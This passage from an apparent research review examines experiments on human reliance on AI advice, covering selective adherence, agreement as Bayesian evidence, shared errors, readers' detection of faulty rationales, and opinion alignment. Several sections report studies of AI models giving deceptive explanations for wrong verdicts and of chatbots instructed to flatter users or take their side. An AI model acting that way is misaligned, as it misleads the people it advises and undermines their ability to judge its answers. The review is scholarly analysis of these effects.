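| Second study, experts' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Third study, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Third study, experts' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

In the second study, people followed the low score 12.3% of the time for the teacher with a Moroccan surname and 8.6% for the one with a Dutch surname, combining both sources of advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count this as evidence of selective adherence, using a one-sided test (p = 0.042). The more usual two-sided test gives p = 0.083. Most of the difference comes from people who saw the experts' score. Among those who saw the algorithm's score, the gap was 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 3. The study was too small to establish that people treated the two sources differently (p = 0.147), but it provides very little evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm.

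Civil servants did the reverse, following the low score less often for the teacher with the Moroccan surname (5.0% against 8.3%, p = 0.020). They were also less likely to follow an algorithm than to follow human experts.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three explanations. Civil servants' training might protect them from prejudice, but other research has found discrimination among professionals too. The civil servants might also have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially as the invitation came from a panel linked to the government. The researchers favour the third explanation, a scandal over childcare benefits. The Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and officials had wrongly accused thousands of families, many from ethnic minorities. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the survey went out in February.

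A third of the civil servants named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, so it was on their minds. Those who didn't know of any public body using algorithms showed no significant difference in how they followed algorithms and experts, which supports the idea that the scandal made people distrust algorithms. The researchers do not report the same check for the teacher's surname. In a survey like this, a sincere change of heart would produce the same answers as a wish to look unprejudiced.

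These studies are only indirect evidence about prior views. Nobody asked participants whether they held the stereotype, and the score came without reasons. Evidence from American courts suggests that the second study's pattern can occur in practice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's analysis of Kentucky cases, where judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one.

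### Agreement as evidence

A reader who believes something for good reasons should expect a reliable adviser to agree, and should have less trust in one who doesn't. A preference for advice that matches the reader's own view can therefore be reasonable, though researchers often describe it as confirmation bias.

Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a claim is true, and is right about such claims 80% of the time. The reader doesn't know how good the AI is. There are even odds that it is right 90% of the time or only 50% of the time. If the AI and the reader make their mistakes independently, the chance that the AI will agree is

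- 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if it is the 90% AI
- 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 if it is the 50% AI

By Bayes' rule, the chance that the reader is dealing with the better AI becomes

- 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 0.60 if the AI agrees
- 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 0.34 if the AI disagrees

One answer has moved an unbiased reader's confidence in the AI from 50% to either 60% or 34%. A trust questionnaire given now would show that the reader, like the police officers and psychologists, trusts advice more when it matches their own judgement.

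The effect on acceptance is even larger. Before the AI answers, the reader should give it a 70% chance of being right, the average of 90% and 50%. Once its answer is known, the chance that this answer is right becomes

- (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90 if the AI agrees
- (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37 if the AI disagrees

An unbiased reader in this position would accept every answer that matched their own judgement and reject every answer that didn't, so the 60-odd-point gap in the income experiment does not prove bias.

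Explanations may seem to have no effect even when they raise readers' trust in an AI. A reader who disagrees with the AI should switch only if they think its general accuracy is higher than their confidence in their own answer. An explanation that raised readers' estimate of the AI's accuracy from 70% to 80% would therefore change the decisions only of those who were between 70% and 80% sure of their own answer. Anyone surer than that would still reject the AI's answer, and anyone less sure would have accepted it without the explanation.

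There is evidence that people give their own views too much weight. In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, people were reluctant to switch to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. The data imply that those who kept their answer were right slightly less than half the time, so someone who knew how accurate the AI was should have switched more often. But participants may not have known how accurate it was, and underestimating an unfamiliar system is a different mistake from rejecting it because it disagrees.

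### When the reader and the AI share an error

The calculation above depends on the reader and the AI making their mistakes independently. If they tend to be wrong about the same things, agreement is much weaker evidence.

Suppose a reader and an AI each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. But if the AI, still right 80% of the time overall, fails on three quarters of the cases that the reader gets wrong, they are both right in 75% of cases and both wrong in 15%. When they agree, they are then right only 83% of the time. A reader who wrongly assumes independence will be 94% sure of a shared answer, although the AI's agreement has only raised the chance of being right from 80% to 83%.

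Shared errors can even make agreement a sign of a worse AI. If the 50% AI in the earlier example is replaced with one that always repeats the reader's answer, agreement lowers the chance that the reader has the better AI from 50% to about 43%, because the repeating AI agrees more often. Disagreement proves that the reader has the better AI, and the reader should switch to its answer, which has a 69% chance of being right. Trusting the AI that agrees and rejecting the one that disagrees would therefore be a mistake in both cases.

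People and AI systems are likely to share errors, since developers often train models on human decisions. Selten and colleagues worry that officers will not correct a biased system when its bias matches their own, and that a system with the bias removed will not persuade them because it contradicts them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers still know little about how human and machine biases interact, and that an AI without a person's bias might instead help to correct it.

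Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied shared errors among 28 pathology experts, most with at least 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. These estimates matter because some genetic tests give false negatives if a sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with help from a real AI model, which gave its own percentage, coloured dots marking the cells it had detected, and an example of each kind of cell. The model's detections were highly accurate on about half of the images and contained many errors on the rest.

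Rosbach and colleagues first looked at cases where the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate all missed in the same direction. For each extra point between the AI's estimate and the expert's first estimate, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's. They point out that this alone doesn't show confirmation bias. An expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate, however far away it was, would produce the same result.

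They therefore estimated how much weight experts gave each number, using cases where both the first and final estimates were wrong by more than five points.

| Distance between the AI and the expert's first estimate | Weight on the AI | Weight on own first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| More than 15 points | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that agreement led the experts to give the AI more weight, which they interpret as confirmation bias, but their analysis has several problems. They kept close cases, where the AI's estimate was near the expert's first estimate, only if the AI was also wrong and all three estimates missed in the same direction. They did not apply this filter to distant cases. If an expert saw the AI's estimate and then overshot the truth on the other side, the filter would have removed a close case but not a distant one. It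 is also hard to separate the effects of the first estimate and the AI's estimate statistically when the two are close together. A more direct measure, the average share of the distance that experts moved towards the AI's estimate, differed much less (0.55 for close cases and 0.49 for distant ones).

Giving less weight to an estimate far from one's own can also be reasonable. If an AI that often miscounts cells gives a figure 40 points away from an experienced pathologist's, the most likely explanation may be that the AI has miscounted.

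The experts were more confident when the AI's estimate was close to theirs (3.87 against 3.24 on a five-point scale). This confidence was misplaced because all of these final estimates were wrong, but the researchers had selected them for being wrong. Across all 20 images, greater confidence after agreement might have been justified. The study shows that an AI's agreement can leave experts confident in a mistake, but it doesn't show that they were more confident than their evidence justified.

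Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none of the doctors changed a wrong diagnosis when the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all the errors. The doctors had no obvious reason to reconsider, so this is less a failure of judgement than a sign that a second opinion helps little when it repeats the first one's mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study that found people agreed more often with an AI that made human-like mistakes than with an equally accurate one that made other kinds.

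One response is to show the AI's answer only when it disagrees with the person's, so that it cannot confirm a mistake. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) tested this, along with showing advice only on request, in a task where people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Delaying advice and showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but people also ignored correct advice more often.

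### Separating reasonable updating from bias

An unbiased reader would also prefer advice that matches their own judgement. To demonstrate bias, an experiment therefore has to show that agreement affects people more than it should, or that it affects a judgement it has no bearing on.

Researchers can test this view by telling people how accurate the AI is and asking how sure they are of their own answer before and after they see the AI's. If the AI is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent of theirs, agreement should multiply their odds of being right by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and disagreement should divide those odds by 2.3. Someone who starts at 80% should rise to 90% or fall to 63%. A person who rises to 90% but falls only to 75% is giving too little weight to the AI's disagreement. Researchers need to compare odds because, in percentage points, an unbiased reader moves further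 after disagreement (17 points) than after agreement (10 points).

This design works best with answers given without a rationale, because a rationale adds evidence, and nobody can say exactly how much that evidence should change a reader's mind. A second design therefore holds the rationale fixed and varies only whether its conclusion matches the reader's view. Researchers could choose a factual question that divides people, record everyone's first answer, and then show them all the same argument, so that readers on both sides see the same evidence and mistakes.

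The researchers should ask readers whether the argument contains a mistake. If they asked only whether the conclusion was true, the two groups would still differ for the legitimate reasons above. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, for example, the explanation about Brazil's population contradicts itself, which is a mistake whatever the reader believes about Brazil. If readers who already agreed with the conclusion missed the mistake more often, their prior view would have affected how they judged the reasoning.

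Even this could be a sensible use of time, because checking is worth less when the answer is more likely to be right. In the example above, an AI that agrees with the reader has a 10% chance of being wrong, and one that disagrees has a 63% chance. A reader with little time should therefore look harder at the answer that disagrees. Paying people for every mistake they find, whichever side the argument supports, would remove this reason for checking one side more than the other.

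Researchers can also randomize what the AI recommends after each person has given a first judgement. *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a sequentially randomized design of this general kind to study how 420 primary care doctors' decisions depended on their initial assessments and the AI's output. Random assignment prevents the AI from agreeing with people mainly on easy cases, where they would be confident anyway.

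An experiment on shared errors could compare two AI systems with the same accuracy, one that fails on the cases people usually get wrong and one that fails on other cases. Readers who understood the difference would gain less confidence from agreeing with the first system. If their confidence rose equally with both, they would be treating agreement with the first as independent evidence, even though it tends to make the same mistakes as people.

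## Whether readers can tell a sound rationale from a faulty one

People who cannot check an AI's answer can still examine the reasons it gives. If explanations mainly persuade, faulty reasons should convince people about as well as sound ones. If explanations help people who can check them, readers should notice the flaws they know enough to catch and miss the others. These predictions are hard to test because a "sound" rationale can mean several things, and most experiments vary more than one of them at once.

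### Four meanings of quality

Suppose someone asks an AI whether the Caspian Sea is saltier than the open ocean. It replies: "No. The Volga, Europe's longest river, flows into it." The answer is right, since the Caspian is about a third as salty as the ocean. Whether the reason is a good one depends on the test:

- *True premises.* The reason passes, because the Volga is Europe's longest river and does flow into the Caspian.
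- *Valid inference.* The reason fails, because the answer does not follow from it. The Jordan flows into the Dead Sea, which is nearly ten times as salty as the ocean.
- *Faithfulness.* The reader can't tell. If the model had memorized the answer from a list of quiz questions, the reason would be a false account of how it got there.
- *Plausibility.* The reason probably passes, since most people know that rivers carry fresh water.

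Suppose the reply had instead been: "No. The Caspian is a freshwater lake, and freshwater lakes are less salty than the ocean." This time the answer follows from the premises, but the first premise is false. Only readers who know that the Caspian is brackish will notice the error.

Strict validity is a demanding standard, because many good everyday reasons make a conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. The Volga rationale is arguably one of them. The Olympic answer is similar, since its conclusion followed only if the list of dates was complete.

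### Reasons for right and wrong verdicts

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict of true or false and could revise their rating. About half the participants saw only the verdict, while the others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half the verdicts were wrong. The researchers call an explanation "honest" if it supports a correct verdict and "deceptive" if it supports a wrong one.

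An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also describes a parallel experiment in which 610 people rated trivia statements. The table gives the average final ratings, calculated from the published regression results.

| | Headlines, verdict only | Headlines, with reasons | Trivia, verdict only | Trivia, with reasons |
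|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, AI right | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.29 | 2.27 |
| False statement, AI wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| True statement, AI right | 3.62 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| True statement, AI wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

For headlines, reasons moved people 0.25 points further towards a wrong verdict, but only 0.07 to 0.15 points further towards a right one. The fall in belief in true headlines was therefore 0.25 points, not the 0.72 points that Danry and colleagues describe. Their figure is an interaction term from their regression, and it equals the sum of all four effects of reasons on headlines in the table.

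They also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading them (by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones). But most people already leaned the right way. The published figures imply average first ratings of about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones. Someone who rates a false headline 2 can move only one point towards "definitely false" but three points towards "definitely true", so a wrong verdict can change the rating more. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the deceptive explanations were better argued.

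For trivia, adding reasons to the AI's verdict made no significant difference. People followed the verdict alone so readily that they rated false statements the AI labeled true (3.48) well above true statements it labeled false (2.43). Danry and colleagues suggest that people are less invested in trivia and so need less persuading. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines. Readers with no view of their own may simply accept the verdict, so reasons would add little.

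At least one of the trivia examples is mislabelled. The researchers treat the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and they label an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Black boxes are orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation would have been right.

### Reasons that do not support the verdict

Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations by logical validity. They counted an explanation as valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict, so an explanation could be valid just by restating the verdict. One true headline was that Newsmax, an American news channel, planned to expand. The explanation for calling it false was that Newsmax was not planning to expand, and they labelled this valid. The explanation for calling it true was that Newsmax had supported Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager, and they labelled this invalid.

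When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline less if the explanation was invalid. Their average rating in the regression was 2.58 with a valid explanation and 2.35 with an invalid one. Ratings were also about 2.35 when people saw a wrong verdict with no explanation. Danry and colleagues take this as a sign that some readers noticed the verdict didn't follow from the explanation, and they recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments.

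Two problems weaken the evidence for this. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so valid and invalid explanations were compared across different headlines. For example, the claim that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it came with a valid explanation, while the claim that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce after Barack Obama admitted he was gay came with an invalid one. People may have doubted the second claim more regardless of its explanation. The researchers also write that they used only ratings from people who saw explanations, but the results table lists 11,780 ratings, the total from all 589 participants.

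In the other cases, the validity of the rationale made no significant difference. When the AI was right, people accepted its verdict about as readily whether or not the reasons given supported it.

In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers tried to separate the effect of the premises from that of the inference by having GPT-4 estimate how likely people were to think each premise true and to think it supported the verdict. Readers' beliefs moved further towards the wrong verdict when the estimated support was higher, but had no significant link with the estimated truth of the premises. This would make sense if readers can judge whether a reason is relevant without knowing whether it is true. However, both scores are GPT-4's estimates of what people would think, and the measured effect of the truth scores is too imprecise to rule out a real one.

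### Whether knowledge or careful thinking protects readers

Participants also answered three questions from an extended version of the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people resist a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored higher were not significantly better at resisting wrong verdicts, whether or not the verdicts came with reasons. Three questions measure this tendency only roughly, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

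Self-rated knowledge of the topic gave people little protection against the AI's wrong verdicts. In Danry and colleagues' regression, each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge lowered belief in false headlines by 0.16 points when people saw only a wrong verdict, and by 0.05 points when they also saw reasons. The reasons seem to have removed most of a small benefit without turning it into a disadvantage, so the regression doesn't support the paper's suggestion that knowledge may have made people more likely to believe false headlines when the AI defended them with reasons. People who claimed more knowledge also believed true headlines more when the AI called them false, by 0.30 points per standard deviation without reasons and 0.21 with them.

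Participants rated their knowledge after they had seen the AI's response. Some may have felt knowledgeable because they had just read an explanation.

### Noticing poor reasons and following the verdict anyway

Readers may accept an AI's answer even when they see that its reasons are bad. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) showed about 300 Americans ten health statements. Participants rated each from −10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct), saw an AI's verdict, and rated it again. One group saw only the verdicts, half of which were wrong. A second group also saw poor reasons, which were vague, supported a different conclusion or had nothing to do with the statement (for example, they were about cats when the statement was about people). A third group saw plausible reasons written by ChatGPT.

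The table shows how many people moved towards the AI's verdict, averaged over the five statements of each kind.

| | No reasons | Poor reasons | Plausible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 55% | 59% | 72% |
| Right verdicts | 60% | 61% | 66% |

Verdicts with poor reasons persuaded people about as much as verdicts alone. Plausible reasons made verdicts more persuasive, and the increase was larger for wrong verdicts than for right ones. As with the headlines, part of this difference may come from people who already leaned toward the right answer and so could shift less toward it. For three of the five statements with wrong verdicts, most people had been right at first. Most people ended up wrong on all three after seeing plausible reasons, on one after seeing poor reasons, and on none after seeing the verdict alone.

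Sergeeva and colleagues emphasize that getting any verdict mattered more than the quality of the reasons. But every group saw a verdict, so the experiment can't show how many people would have changed their ratings just from being asked twice.

In the group given poor reasons, 42% of readers complained about the quality of the advice, yet between 41% and 79% moved towards the AI's verdict, depending on the statement. A reader can reasonably ignore a bad argument and still give the verdict some weight, because a bad argument for a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. But an AI that talks about cats when the question is about people gives readers a reason to doubt its verdicts, and these readers still moved, on average, no less than people who had seen no such sign of unreliability.

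Participants' trust in the system, reported at the end, was only weakly related to how far they changed their ratings. The correlation averaged about 0.30 across the ten statements when the system gave no reasons and 0.16 when it gave plausible ones. Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people given no reasons rely on the system's reputation, while people given a plausible argument judge it on its merits. However, judging these arguments on their merits led more people to the wrong answer.

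### Trust in misleading explanations

More recent models write better explanations, and people may also have grown warier of them. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and had misleading ones. For each answer, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they mainly based the rating on.

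In the roughly 65% of cases where people said they relied mainly on the explanation, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference easily explained by chance. Fan and colleagues make this their main result and write in the abstract that trust was nearly identical for the two kinds of explanation. This result excludes cases where people said they relied mainly on their own knowledge. In those cases, the gap was much wider, with average trust at 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all cases, trust was about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones.

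Trust also depended on the question's difficulty and subject. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. People also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and health, and in business, but about a point less in mathematics and logic, and in law and the social sciences. Fan and colleagues suggest that people can spot a flaw in a chain of reasoning more easily than a false fact. Participants may also have known more of the answers in some subjects than in others.

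People who said at the start that they strongly trusted AI gave right answers a trust rating of 5.78 and wrong answers 4.61. This 1.17-point drop was the largest among the groups with different levels of initial trust, and compares with about 0.4 for participants as a whole, although people who start out sceptical have less room to drop. The strongly trusting group still trusted wrong answers more than the other groups did, and Fan and colleagues count them among the most vulnerable. It would be more accurate to say that they had a lenient threshold for accepting answers, since their ratings did separate right answers from wrong ones. Trust also fell more among people with a bachelor's or master's degree (by nearly 0.6 points) than among people with less education (0.19).

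Seeing 30 misleading explanations made people only slightly warier. In the researchers' statistical model, average trust fell by about 0.2 points over the 40 questions. They report much steeper falls after runs of misleading explanations that people had "detected", but they counted any trust rating from 1 to 3 as a detection, so people with long runs may simply be those who give low ratings.

The experiment measured stated trust and did not record whether people would have accepted the answers. Misleading explanations always came with wrong answers, so when trust fell, participants may have noticed a flaw in the explanation or may just have known that the answer was wrong.

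### Language models as judges

Some researchers use language models in place of human readers. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, did this with explanations of a program that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. A standard method estimated how much each input, such as the previous week's use, had contributed to a forecast. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned these estimates into prose and then acted as the readers.

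The explanations did not measurably improve the judges' accuracy on any of five tasks. When estimating how far off each forecast was, the judges were right 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with one, and 45.8% with an explanation from a different week. Their average confidence, in the same order, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence rose because there was text to read, whatever it said, though the increase in confidence with the wrong week's explanation was small and just short of significance (p = 0.051).

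In another task, the researchers distorted the inputs so that past electricity use looked too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The judges had to decide whether each forecast was reliable. The percentages below are from Lukassen and colleagues, and d′ (discrimination) and c (the acceptance threshold) are calculated from them.

| | Normal forecasts called reliable | Distorted forecasts called reliable | d′ | c |
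|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 95.0% | 70.0% | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| Written explanation | 98.3% | 85.0% | 1.09 | −1.58 |

In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, explanations made judges more willing to call any forecast reliable, as the persuasion view predicts. Judges who saw explanations flagged half as many unreliable forecasts. The paper describes this as a reduced ability to flag them, but the judges' ability to tell unreliable forecasts from reliable ones hardly changed.

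The explanations in this task were faithful in the sense that they accurately reported the estimated influence of each input, but they presented a forecast based on nonsensical data as if it were reasonable.

Human readers might do better or worse than the language models. People know that households use more electricity in winter, but the models presumably had this knowledge too and mostly failed to use it. Lukassen and colleagues expect fluent text to sway people more easily, but acknowledge that only an experiment with people can show this.

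### What readers notice and what they miss

Readers react to some flaws in the text itself, which they can spot with little knowledge of the subject. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and participants in Sergeeva and colleagues' study complained about irrelevant and vague reasons.

A false premise is harder to spot, because the reader has to know the fact already or look it up. This would explain why Fan and colleagues' participants separated right answers from wrong ones much better on easy questions and when they relied on their own knowledge. It also suggests that judging rationales could get harder as models produce fewer contradictions and irrelevant remarks, because a larger share of the remaining mistakes will probably be ones that readers miss.

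These experiments cannot show how much readers react to faulty reasons and how much they react to wrong answers. The two are hard to separate because any rationale for a wrong answer must contain a false premise or an invalid inference. But researchers can attach faulty reasons to right answers. An experiment could show each question in three versions: a right answer with sound reasons, a right answer with faulty reasons, and a wrong answer with faulty reasons. Comparing the first two would isolate the effect of the reasons, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of the answer.

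If researchers tested readers' knowledge beforehand, they could choose false premises about things each reader does or doesn't know. They could also ask readers to mark the faulty sentence, not just accept or reject the answer. A reader who finds the flaw can still be right to accept a correct answer, but measuring acceptance alone would not distinguish that reader from one who missed the flaw.

None of these experiments tested whether people notice that a rationale is unfaithful. A single rationale usually gives no sign of this, but a false account of how a model works may fail to predict what the model does next. Researchers could test whether people notice such failures by using a model whose rule is known, such as González and colleagues' last-word model. Some participants would read the true rule, and others would read a false one that sounds more sensible, such as choosing the sentence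 closest in meaning to the question. After seeing a series of the model's answers, both groups would say whether they thought the rule they had read was correct.

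## Whether agreement on contested opinions earns unwarranted trust

A contested question, such as whether the rich should pay more tax, may have no right answer. The usual measures of overreliance therefore do not apply to someone who trusts an AI more because it shares their view.

### Unwarranted trust without an answer key

Trust can still be unwarranted if it carries over to matters of fact. An AI's opinion on gender quotas is very weak evidence of whether it can add up a bill or list a drug's side effects. If people who share its opinion accept more of its wrong answers to such questions than others do, they are trusting it too much. Some carry-over is reasonable, because opinions rest partly on facts. A person who supports animal research because of what it has done for medicine has some reason to think an AI with the same opinion knows the same history.

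Another sign of unwarranted trust would be if people overlooked a mistake in an argument for their own side but noticed the same mistake in an argument for the other side, because they would not be judging the reasoning on its merits.

An AI's agreement can also be worthless as evidence because the AI would have agreed whatever the user's opinion. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. A model can do this without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in the selection of evidence people see, as when an AI offers only examples that fit the user's guess.

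### Sharing an opinion with a chatbot

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the UK each discussed one of five topics with a GPT-5 chat model for three to five minutes. The topics were quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, taxes on the rich, animal research and limits on hate speech. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, told the model to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Before the chat, participants rated their agreement with four statements about the topic. Afterwards, they rated the chatbot and then the four statements again.

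The table gives averages, calculated from the published regression results, for people whose first opinion was one point from neutral on a scale from −2 to 2. Ratings are out of 5.

| | Model shared their opinion | Model opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.66 | 3.13 |
| Competence | 4.08 | 3.65 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.87 | 3.35 |
| Satisfaction | 3.67 | 3.31 |
| Movement towards the model's side | 0.05 | 0.35 |

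People also found the model warmer when its stated opinion matched theirs. The trust and competence questions were about whether the chatbot was reliable, intelligent and capable, which is much broader than whether it was right about space exploration. Both columns describe the same model, so the gap in perceived competence can't come from a difference in ability.

Participants did not know this, and they could judge the model on more than its opinion. In a sample conversation, the agreeing model opens its replies with "Exactly!" and "Absolutely!", while the opposing model disputes nearly everything the person writes. Some of the extra trust may therefore be a response to encouragement. The effect of sharing an opinion was also modest, with a standardized size of 0.22 for trust and 0.19 for competence, and opinions explained only about 5% of the differences in trust between participants.

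Matching the user's personality did not have this effect. The standardized effects were slightly negative (−0.07 for trust and −0.06 for competence). Introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did, and both groups trusted the extroverted model about equally. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may find it harder to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner.

The last row of the table seems to contradict the others, since people moved further towards the model they rated as less persuasive. Regression to the mean could explain this. People who score high on a short questionnaire tend to score a little lower the next time, and low scorers a little higher, even if nothing happens in between. This drift looks like persuasion when the model opposes someone and hides persuasion when the model agrees. A drift of about 0.15 points for each point of initial opinion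 would explain the whole difference. The experiment had no group that answered the questions twice without discussing the topic, so it can't rule this out.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups shows that the model changed opinions. Among people who started with the same view, those who talked to the model arguing in favour ended up about 0.4 points more favourable than those who talked to the model arguing against.

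*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also found that people moved towards the AI's opinions. The researchers had the AI disagree with participants on half of the opinion questions. Agreement then rose from 50.0% to 65.2%, so at least three in ten of the initial disagreements ended in agreement. The rise was about the same for factual claims (16.7 points).

None of this shows whether people who share a chatbot's opinions accept more of its factual mistakes. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) comes closer by having left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots fact-check political headlines. Whether participants thought the chatbot shared their politics affected how much its verdict changed their trust in a headline, but only when the headline was politically distant from them. This suggests limits to how far shared opinions affect trust in a chatbot's factual claims,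 although political headlines are still related to the chatbot's politics.

### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models take the user's side in a conflict. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong, choosing only posts where readers had voted against the writer. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of these cases.

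They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a flattering or a critical chatbot over eight turns.

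The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with the flattering reply than with the critical one, on seven-point scales.

| | First experiment | Second | Third (live chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
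| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants trusted the flattering adviser more and were more inclined to consult it again. But trust differed by at most about half to two thirds of a point, while their view of their own behaviour differed by one to two points. When they wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who got the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the flattering one.

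Cheng and colleagues describe the first row as an increase in people's conviction that they were right, but the experiments show only that people were more convinced after flattery than after criticism. Criticism may have lowered their conviction as much as flattery raised it, or more. The researchers did not include a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as mild approval. If criticism caused much of the difference, the result is further evidence that an AI can change the minds of people it disagrees with.

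It is also unclear how often the flattering adviser was wrong. The forum's vote is a rough standard for judging the imagined conflicts, though it reflects the norms of one online community. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a 2026 reply to a letter in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people want different things from an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. There was no vote on the real conflicts, and some participants may well have been in the right. Their trust was still poorly founded, because the experimenters had set the chatbot to take their side before they described the conflict.

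Participants had only one conversation in which to notice the flattery. According to Stanford (2026), where the lead researchers work, they called the flattering and critical AIs objective equally often. The flattering replies rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. In the second experiment, flattery had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

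People can recognize flattery when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic as far more sycophantic than others (d = 2.32). Those chatbots may have been more blatant. People may also notice that an adviser is agreeable without concluding that its agreement is worth little.

### One advisor or two

Some contested questions have answers that can be verified. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and 34 with sceptical ones. Each participant judged whether a claim was true, discussed it with AI over three rounds, and then judged it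 again.

In half of the 896 sessions, a single AI advisor argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. In the other sessions, two AI debaters argued for opposite answers. All advisors and debaters were GPT-4o and had sources to cite. Judges could ask questions in both formats.

| Judges' accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single advisor, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 63.4% | 56.0% |
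| Sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |

Rahman and colleagues say the single advisor did poorly partly because disagreement with a judge "frequently triggers resistance", but their own figures show something else. The next table gives the share of single-advisor sessions in which the judge's final answer matched the advisor's, with the number of sessions in brackets.

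| | Advisor right | Advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor agreed with the judge's first answer | 89.6% (135) | 81.1% (90) |
| Advisor disagreed with it | 74.7% (83) | 50.7% (140) |

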